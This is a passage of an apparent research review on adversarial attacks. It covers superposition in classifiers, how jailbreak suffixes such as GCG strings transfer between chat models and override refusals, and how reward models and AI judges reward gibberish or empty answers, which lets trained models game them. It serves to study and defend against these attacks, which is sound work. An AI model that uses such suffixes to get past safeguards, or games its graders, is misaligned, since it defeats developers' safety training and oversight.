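Nobody can yet set the level of superposition in a realistic classifier, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which is consistent with those versions having less interference. Images altered by a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries in the last stage as unaltered images did. However, Shi and colleagues note that reconstruction quality is an untested proxy for superposition. They also note that Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently, found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

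Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict individual attacks. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one category, and the right answer is the category with the most evidence in total. The network has to squeeze this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are categories. To turn answer j into answer k, the most efficient attack changes each input i in proportion to:

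wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

Here w is the direction that the network uses for a category. The formula implies that an attack should also alter the evidence for any third category whose direction overlaps with the difference between the old and new answers' directions. A standard search that did not use the formula found almost the same attacks, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

In this task, unlike with photographs, the researchers can recompute the right answer after every change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not. When they gave the network as many dimensions as categories, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The input data had not become less fragile, so the narrow network's vulnerability must have come from the way it stored the data.

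Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers in which they had narrowed the layer before the final decision. One attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues report that robustness stayed low at every width, so crowding in the final layer cannot be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim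 that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

The two explanations may be partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that relabelled pictures teach a new classifier because the adversarial change activates many overlapping features that are useful in ordinary pictures. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi looked for a closer link in the same kind of toy network. Of 100 features, 30 were strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (values multiplied by 0.2), and Elimadi treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features.

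The match is exact, but the set-up made it likely. The allowed attack was several times larger than a weak feature's maximum value, so the adversary could overwhelm any weak feature. The network was also trained to reproduce its inputs with minimal squared error, so dropping a weak feature added little to the loss. Dropping a feature 30 times weaker than another added about 900 times less. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a non-robust feature must predict a label, and this task had no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy features are only an approximation.

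### What changes when the input is text

All of these definitions depend on which changes the adversary may make. For photographs, the natural choice is to allow changes too small to see, since they leave the correct category the same. But Ilyas and colleagues stress that people chose this measure of similarity, and that ordinary training gives a classifier no information about it. The choice is much less clear for text.

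An adversary can change a pixel's colour value by a tiny amount, but can only change text by whole tokens. Limiting the number of words changed does not reliably limit the change in meaning. Replacing "Kenya" with "Korea" in "Which continent is Kenya in?" changes one word and also the right answer, while rephrasing the question as "What part of the world does Kenya belong to?" changes most of the words and keeps the answer the same. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on which changes are allowed. A feature could survive paraphrasing but fail when the adversary adds distracting words at the end, or the reverse.

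Adding words can also change the right answer. "Nobody" at the start of a sentence may turn it into a real contradiction, so some of the errors Wallace and colleagues counted may have been reasonable responses to the altered sentence. The word "tv" is a better example because adding it doesn't change the right answer.

The closest match to an adversarial image is probably the single changed letter in a news story, which fooled a classifier but made little difference to people. An adversarial suffix is easy to see and may be longer than the request. A classifier that gives different answers for two pictures that look identical has failed to treat them as the same, whereas a model that responds to a suffix has let visibly different text affect its output. People might find it harder to ignore the extra text than to treat the two pictures as the same, so a comparison with human readers is needed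 before calling the two failures equivalent.

Usefulness is also harder to define for a suffix. The formula averages over ordinary data, so it can measure how well "nobody" predicts a contradiction. But a string found by GCG practically never occurs in ordinary text, so the formula can't measure its usefulness. If a useful feature is involved, it must be some internal pattern that the string activates. The formula also requires a right answer, y. A photograph has one, but most requests, such as one for a list of the benefits of yoga, do not. Refusal is an exception, because y could be +1 for requests that a model should refuse and −1 for the rest. Anyone who adapts the relabelling experiment to language models has to settle these points first.

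The argument about superposition applies more easily to language models, because it concerns a network's internal activity, which is continuous in them too. Stevinson and colleagues point out that one version of Llama 3 has more than 128,000 possible output tokens but only 4,096 dimensions to represent them, so the output directions cannot all be at right angles. However, an attacker typing text can produce only the internal activity that some sequence of tokens causes, whereas an attacker can change an image classifier's input in almost any direction. The experiments on superposition used artificial data and photographs, so they do not show how many harmful combinations of features a typed prompt could activate.

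## Whether language-model triggers reflect shared features or quirks of one model

A trigger that exploits a pattern in the training data should also work on other models trained on similar data, because they should have learned the same pattern, while a trigger that exploits an accident of one network's weights should fail on them. Researchers have trained several copies of one network with image classifiers, but doing this with a chat model is very expensive. Most studies therefore compare models that companies and universities have already released, which differ in many ways at once.

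Successful transfer is hard to interpret. Most open chat models have similar architectures, and several are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so they could share a weakness that has little to do with the data. Some were trained on another model's answers and may have picked up its quirks. A trigger may also transfer because it contains readable words that any model can use.

Failed transfer is also ambiguous. The second model may have learned the same pattern along with a stronger tendency to refuse, or the search may have added tokens that help only on the original model. The "why" trigger, for example, worked better on a different model after it was shortened. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates do not apply to the frontier and reasoning models of 2026.

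### Transfer between chat models

An early case suggests that readable words can explain some transfer. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that the GPT-2 trigger from Wallace and colleagues also worked, unchanged, on a different model, OPT-350M. They compared GPT-2's internal representations of three triggers with its representations of ordinary sentences, and each trigger was closest to the kind of text it had been designed to produce. One trigger, "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally", was meant to make the model defend the flat-earth theory. Its representation was close to those of sentences on both sides of the question, and the model sometimes responded by opposing the theory. The string conveyed only a topic, which a second model could also get from "earth" and "spherical". The evidence is limited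 to three triggers and depends on a dimension-reduction method that can distort distances.

The best-known claims of transfer are about GCG suffixes. For the commercial models of 2023, Zou and colleagues reported both the success rate of a single suffix found on four open models and the share of requests for which at least one of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
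|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The middle column is a better measure of how much a particular string exploits something the models share, though the last column has the most striking figures. Early in the search, the suffix worked better on the commercial models as its loss on the open models fell. Later, the loss levelled off and transfer declined, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. The search seems to have found a shared weakness first and then begun to exploit quirks of the open models.

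In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) repeated the searches and tested the suffixes on 13 open models, measuring how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. On the six models whose developers had used preference training for safety, the average increase was close to zero. They reproduced most of the original results on the models that both studies tested, so they attribute the different conclusion to their wider choice of models.

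Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 did not work on the 13-billion version, or the other way round. This is weaker evidence for quirks than it would usually be for two models from the same developer and family, because the suffixes found directly on the larger model barely worked even there. They raised its share of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three had no effect even after a full day of searching.

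The seven models without preference training are more informative, because searches for triggers usually succeed on them. Transfer among them was uneven. For example, suffixes found on Vicuna worked on Koala but not on OpenChat-3.5. Vicuna and Koala were both trained on answers from larger chat models, so they may have inherited the same weakness.

### Preference training and fine-tuning alone

How easily a search succeeded depended heavily on how developers had trained the model for safety. After 100 steps, GCG suffixes still had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, both of which had preference training. By then, the suffixes had raised the share of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points on the models trained for safety by fine-tuning alone.

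Meade and colleagues made one of those models, an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat, by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on the chat version's answers. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but the search found suffixes that got past its refusals within the first few steps. So the imitation learned to refuse without acquiring the original's resistance to triggers, although both had the same base model.

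Preference training may not be the cause of that resistance. In a more controlled test, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning and the other by a method that learns directly from comparisons between answers. Suffixes worked equally well on both. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for the second method to work properly. Several of the more resistant models had also been tested extensively by people trying to make them misbehave, so the amount and variety of safety training could explain their resistance.

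### Measurements that predict transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looked for measurable properties that predict when a suffix will carry over. For each of four small models, the researchers used GCG to find 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of their data therefore concerns universality within a single model, but they also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

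They compared the model's activity at the end of the prompt with and without the suffix. If a is the activity for the request alone, a′ the activity with the suffix, and r the refusal direction, then:

suffix push = (a · r) − (a′ · r)

Suppose the refusal direction r is (1, 0), and the suffix moves the activity from (6, 3) to (2, 6). The push away from refusal is 6 − 2 = 4. The activity also moves by 3 at right angles to r, a change the researchers call the orthogonal shift. Their third measure, how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, is 6.

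The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Values below 1 mean that success becomes less likely. The figures are converted from the study's regression coefficients.

| Measure | Within one model, range over four models | Llama 3.2 suffixes used on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 2.9 to 37 | 3.8 |
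| Orthogonal shift | 0.46 to 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Refusal activity for the request alone | 0.008 to 0.84 | 0.28 |

Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less than the push away from refusal. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity at most roughly doubled the odds of success, and similarity explained less than 5% of the variation. This counts against the idea that a suffix works by adding content suited to a particular request.

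Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 often transferred to Qwen, but those found on Qwen hardly ever transferred to Llama 3.2, which left too few successes for any measure to predict them. The results describe what a successful suffix does to the refusal signal, but not why a string found on one model should have that effect on another.

### Similar representations and borrowed answers

One possible explanation is that the two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models. They recorded each model's activity on 10,000 harmless instructions and listed each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours. They scored two models' similarity by dividing the number of neighbour links found in both by the number found in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every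 instruction, each instruction would have 150 different links, and the score would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

The researchers then tested 33 kinds of jailbreak, not only nonsense suffixes. They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it succeeded on another. This measure shows whether the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models, which can be true even if one model resists most jailbreaks. Prediction was never poor between very similar models, but it was also good between some dissimilar ones.

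Angell and colleagues made some models more alike to test whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer. They fine-tuned a student model from one family on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and repeated this with three pairs. Afterwards, the student represented instructions more like its teacher did, and jailbreaks that worked on the student were more likely to work on the teacher.

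The experiment supports the suspicion that the original GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Their success rate on GPT-3.5 may therefore overstate how much unrelated models have in common.

The experiment also suggests that the shared weakness is part of how models process ordinary requests. The teacher's answers contained no jailbreaks and no replies to harmful requests, so the student could not have copied the teacher's reactions to them. The student became more like the teacher on harmless instructions, and the overlap in their jailbreaks also increased. If jailbreaks depended only on quirks of each network, this training should have had little effect on how well they transferred.

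### Suffixes that impose a style of answer

In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (2024), Wei Zhao and colleagues (not the group that separated harmfulness from refusal) looked for the feature that a suffix might exploit. They noted that GCG suffixes sometimes make a model answer point by point, and wondered whether a harmless style of answer could itself act as a trigger.

They took harmless questions and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers as poems or numbered lists. In one list, the first point is that the capital of France is Paris, and the second begins by saying that the capital "is actually a city". For each style, they searched for a suffix that made a model answer in that style, then tested it on 500 new harmless requests. All three models they tested used the intended style more than 94% of the time.

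These suffixes were lists of numbers inserted where token embeddings would normally go, so nobody could type them into a chat window. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added versions made of real tokens and tried both kinds on 520 harmful requests.

| Model and form of suffix | Poem style produced | List style produced | Refusal overridden, poem | Refusal overridden, list |
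|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, numbers | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2, text | 88.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3, numbers | 85.4% | 94.4% | 5.4% | 93.6% |
| Mistral, numbers | 94.4% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral, text | 77.0% | 88.4% | 66.8% | 88.3% |

On Llama 2, the poem and list suffixes imposed their styles about equally well, but only the list suffix regularly overrode refusal, so the strength of the style cannot explain the difference. The difference might come from how the answer opens. A numbered list normally starts with "1." rather than "I cannot", while a poem can start with almost anything, including a refusal. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer.

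With the poem suffix, the model's final internal state for the request plus the suffix correlated at 0.95 with its state for the request alone and at 0.54 with its state for the suffix alone. With the list suffix, the figures were 0.47 and 0.78. The list suffix displaced much more of the request's influence on the first word of the reply than the poem suffix did.

Zhao and colleagues call these styles features, but unlike the features in the image experiments, a style need not predict anything in ordinary data. The search was designed to produce a chosen style, so the high style scores are unsurprising.

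The researchers also ran the opposite kind of search, looking for suffixes that produced harmful replies, and then added those suffixes to harmless requests. With one suffix, the model answered a request for three tips on staying healthy partly in the form of a program in BASIC, an old programming language. Another suffix made the model repeat itself. The two styles appeared in 54% to 63% of replies to harmless requests. But the researchers found these styles by reading the outputs of many suffixes, and say some of the others produced no recognizable style.

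### Why a list of numbers may fail on another model

Zhao and colleagues tested each suffix on new requests to the same model, but not on other models. A suffix made of numbers would probably not transfer even if the models had learned the same features.

Two networks can give the same answer to every typed text even if they use their internal numbers differently. For example, one might use its first number for requests about places and its second for requests for a list, while the other does the reverse. Adding 1 to the first number would then push one network towards naming a place and the other towards writing a list.

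Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, turned this into a proof. They write the first network's output as w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of input x. The second network computes the same outputs from a rotated version of that representation. For a random rotation, the most effective internal change to the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, because it is as likely to push one way as the other. Ignoring the sign, the typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is approximately:

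√(2 / (πH))

H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is about 0.012, so about 1% of the effect carries over.

Tests on real language models agreed with the proof. Gupta and colleagues optimized strings of 80 artificial embeddings against one model and inserted them into others with the same number of dimensions, but the strings rarely made those models more harmful. Text suffixes were much less predictable in tests on 16 models that process images as well as text, where a suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing the image-processing component made little or no difference. Much of the successful transfer may therefore come from shared ancestry rather than from patterns that each model learned separately.

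So an artificial embedding's failure to transfer between two models is not evidence that they learned different features. But in the separate searches by Zhao and colleagues, list suffixes overrode refusal on every model, and poem suffixes almost never did on Llama 2 or Llama 3. The models seem to share a vulnerability tied to one style of answer, even if no single suffix would exploit it on all of them.

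### Harmless training examples with the same effect

The weakness also appears without any suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 1,000 harmless examples, in different styles, and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The GPT models in the table are versions from 2024.

| Training examples | Llama 2 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
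| Ordinary answers | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poems | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Numbered lists | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |

Training a model to answer everything as a list caused most of the damage. Fine-tuning in itself was not the cause, since ordinary harmless examples had almost no effect on GPT-4o. A nonsense suffix may therefore sometimes work by activating a feature that people can easily recognize, such as list formatting, which has nothing to do with whether the model should help.

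A trigger may reflect both a shared feature and a quirk of one model. In models from several developers, a list format tends to displace a refusal, but the string that activates this tendency may depend on the details of one network. A suffix could therefore exploit a shared weakness and still fail to transfer to other models.

### What model size and adversarial training change

If larger models relied more on meaning, they should be harder to mislead with nonsense. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this mostly on harmless classification tasks, such as recognizing spam, judging film reviews and saying which of two words is longer. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They then used GCG to search for a separate ten-token suffix for each test example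 a model had classified correctly.

Larger models resisted suffixes better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, suffixes succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, accuracy without an attack rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but resistance to suffixes did not improve.

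Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at maintaining their refusals. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because larger models also needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training on GCG suffixes reduced the success rate of new GCG suffixes from above 90% to below 20%. The training also protected the classifiers against a different search method, so they had learned more than a list of forbidden strings.

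The researchers then moved the nonsense strings to other places in the text. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their protection when the strings came 90% of the way through, but small ones kept much less. No model was reliably protected when the strings came at the start, although the researchers ran this test with only one random seed. A model that had learned that such strings are irrelevant to whether an email is spam should have ignored them anywhere. These models had learned something narrower that depended partly on the strings' position, though the larger ones generalized further.

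Attackers kept an advantage at every model size in the study. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks became more successful. The advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

Adversarial training can also change how a model does a task it already does well. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared models trained from the same copy of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens. One had ordinary training, while another also trained on inputs whose token embeddings had small, deliberately harmful changes. After training, such changes raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the adversarially trained model's by 0.36.

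Both models were more than 99% accurate at completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". The robust model used 26% fewer features for this task, counted with a sparse autoencoder. Elimadi also measured how many connections between parts of the network were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
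|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model needed thousands of extra connections to reproduce the last part of its behaviour. One explanation is that many weak connections each contributed a little, and adversarial training removed much of that contribution. The superposition account of adversarial attacks also depends on many small effects adding up, so the result is consistent with that account but does not test it directly. Elimadi did not test whether the robust model resists triggers made of real tokens.

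Adversarial training made the model less sensitive to small changes, but it also weakened an ability that is useful for ordinary text. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The exhibition ran from 1741 to 17" with a later year. The probability it gave to later years, minus the probability it gave to other years, fell from 0.67 in the ordinary model to 0.44 in the adversarially trained one.

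## Reward models and AI judges tested with meaningless answers

The experiments so far tested models that answer users. Developers also use models to grade those answers during training, and if a grader rewards nonsense, the models that learn from it may produce nonsense. These graders include reward models, which score each response, and AI judges, which are language models that read a response and give a verdict, such as whether it is correct. Reward models are meant to represent human preferences in training, so their scores for meaningless text are directly relevant to value learning, the effort to have AI systems acquire human values from data.

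### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers modify to output a single number and then train on people's choices between pairs of responses. The formula given earlier for turning two scores into a predicted preference is called the Bradley–Terry formula, and it can also be written as:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

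The loss is −log P for the response that the person chose.

Suppose a user asks which continent Kenya is in, and a person prefers "Africa" to "Nairobi". If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.7, the formula gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.01), or a 62% chance that "Africa" is preferred, and the loss is 0.47. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores reach 1.6 and 0.4, the chance is 77% and the loss is 0.26.

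The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. It also covers only responses that someone has compared. If nobody compared "Africa" with a row of code fragments, the loss does not directly set the fragments' score. That score depends on how the network generalizes from the comparisons and on what it learned in pretraining.

### Every token as an answer

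Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, code, emoji and blank space.

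Two small models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder". It also favoured "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

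Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these names appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalize the names themselves. If so, the names work as cues to the label, much as "nobody" did in the sentence-comparison task.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The models scored the same items, of which there were more than 7,000. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the visitors agreed on about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank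 among the models was 320. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, which could explain some of their disagreement with the models but not the models' disagreement with each other.

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should. The models were also more sensitive to differences among positive words when the question was positive. When it was negative, they were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only half of the models showed this effect. The researchers point out that people comparing responses are usually asked to pick the better one rather than the worse one, and this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

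Many tokens scored badly as answers to both what the best thing is and what the worst thing is, which is reasonable for tokens such as code fragments that answer neither question. A few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both.

The researchers also used GCG to search for longer answers. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" a score of 9.05, although the asterisks are formatting marks that add nothing to the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 4.5 points predicts that about 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks.

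A reward model inherits some of its preferences from the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models had the same leanings in their next-word probabilities, and the difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. A high score can therefore partly reflect the choice of base model rather than the views of the people who compared the responses.

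### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

Single code fragments scored badly, but a search can find long sequences of them that score very well. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to find unreadable responses to 100 ordinary requests. One of their two targets was a Llama-based reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table gives average scores from the more successful of two search versions for each model. Scores are comparable only within a column.

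| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimized gibberish | 43.78 | 16.86 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same requests. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A response that repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

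Random tokens scored low, so the reward model does not simply favour strange text. The high scores did not come from a few powerful fragments either. When the researchers cut responses from the other version of the search from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. By contrast, "Phoenix" and "mushrooms" contributed their ordinary meanings to the nonsense prompts that contained them.

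Zhang and colleagues ran their search without the drift penalty that preference training usually includes to discourage a model from abandoning ordinary language. Their results show that the reward model's scores can be badly wrong, but not that a chatbot in normal training would find the same gibberish.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) came across a similar failure while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer reasoning questions, even though they were using a drift penalty. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, received the question, a reference answer and the response, and the smaller model earned a reward whenever the judge output "yes".

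During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, and 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge marked them correct. The average and the worst case cover all ten answers on five sets of questions.

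| Judge | Blank space, school arithmetic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 88.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14.4% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 17.2% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer to 24.4% of school arithmetic problems. Its worst result was for "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which it accepted for more than half of them.

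The larger Qwen judge did much worse than the smaller one, so the cause is unlikely to be a lack of ability. The researchers suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the response. They tested this by giving the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Where this explanation holds, the judge could distinguish an empty answer from a correct one but was checking its own solution instead of the response.

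The failure also depends on the setting. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) tried the same kind of attack on five AI judges that check the results of security tests. The attack changed the verdict in at most 20% of cases and had no effect on the verdicts of three of the judges. A fixed rule that looked for a marker in the text failed every time.

### What the retrained judge learned

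To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160,000 existing examples of judged answers and 20,000 new ones. Each new example paired the first sentence of a solution, such as a promise to find the mode and median, with the label "no". None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples. The retrained judge accepted empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst.

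Most of that improvement came from training on the 160,000 original examples. Another judge, built on the same base model and trained on those examples alone, averaged 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. The new examples mainly improved the worst case, which was 11.5% without them.

The judge's agreement with human markers stayed about the same after the repair (0.90 with the new examples and 0.91 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it had not started rejecting everything. The repair also did not clearly improve the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on one public test of judges was 94.5% with the new examples and 95.0% without them, and on a harder version it was 84.4% and 82.5%. The judge seems to have learned that an opening sentence is not an answer, which is useful but much narrower than learning what makes an answer correct.

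*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) tested both judges on strings that neither had seen. The strings came from a search for short, fairly natural text that fooled other judges. On competition mathematics, at least one string fooled the repaired judge on 9.6% of problems and the judge without the new examples on 10.8%. On a separate collection of strings, the average rates were 1.0% and 1.5%. The 20,000 examples therefore added little protection against new strings. However, both judges were already fairly robust, and neither accepted a wrong solution with the strings added to the end. A search aimed directly at the repaired judge might have found more failures.

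Li and colleagues also retrained other judges on the strings they had found, taking each judge's training strings from models in its own family. Before retraining, at least one of these strings fooled one judge, Omni-Judge, on 99.1% of problems, and afterwards none fooled it on any. But the same measure for strings found on other families rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%, so Omni-Judge had learned to reject only known patterns. When the researchers gave equal weight to nine kinds of string, the rate for other families fell to 10.0%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge learned a broader rule from the same kind of retraining. Its rate for strings from other families fell from 98.3% to 0.4% even without this balancing.

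### Errors that a model in training will exploit

The harm a judge does in training depends on which answers it gets wrong, as well as how often. Suppose a judge makes random mistakes, rejecting 20% of correct answers and accepting 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers, but more weakly. Now suppose the judge is always right except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. If a model solves 40% of the problems, it gets an average reward of 0.4 without the word and 1 with it. Each time the model happens to use the word, training makes it more likely to do so again.

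Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created both situations. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific faults to an otherwise accurate checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word. It improved for a while and then stalled, because almost every answer earned the full reward, whether right or wrong.

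A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" did far more damage. The model began to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and it lost the ability to do the sums. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

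According to Egashira and colleagues, the outcome depends on how often the model produces the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brings. A fault can cause collapse even if it affects very few answers at first, because training makes those answers more common. In the same experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time did not become common.

This separates most GCG strings from phrases like "Thought process:". Li and colleagues report perplexities of a million to 100 million for strings from gradient-guided searches, compared with 1 to 100 for the strings they found themselves. A perplexity of a million means that each token has a typical probability of about one in a million, so a model would write a particular 20-token string about once in 10^120 attempts, whereas it writes "Thought process:" all the time. But training can also approach improbable text in small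 steps if each step earns a little more reward. The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers came from reinforcement learning of this kind.

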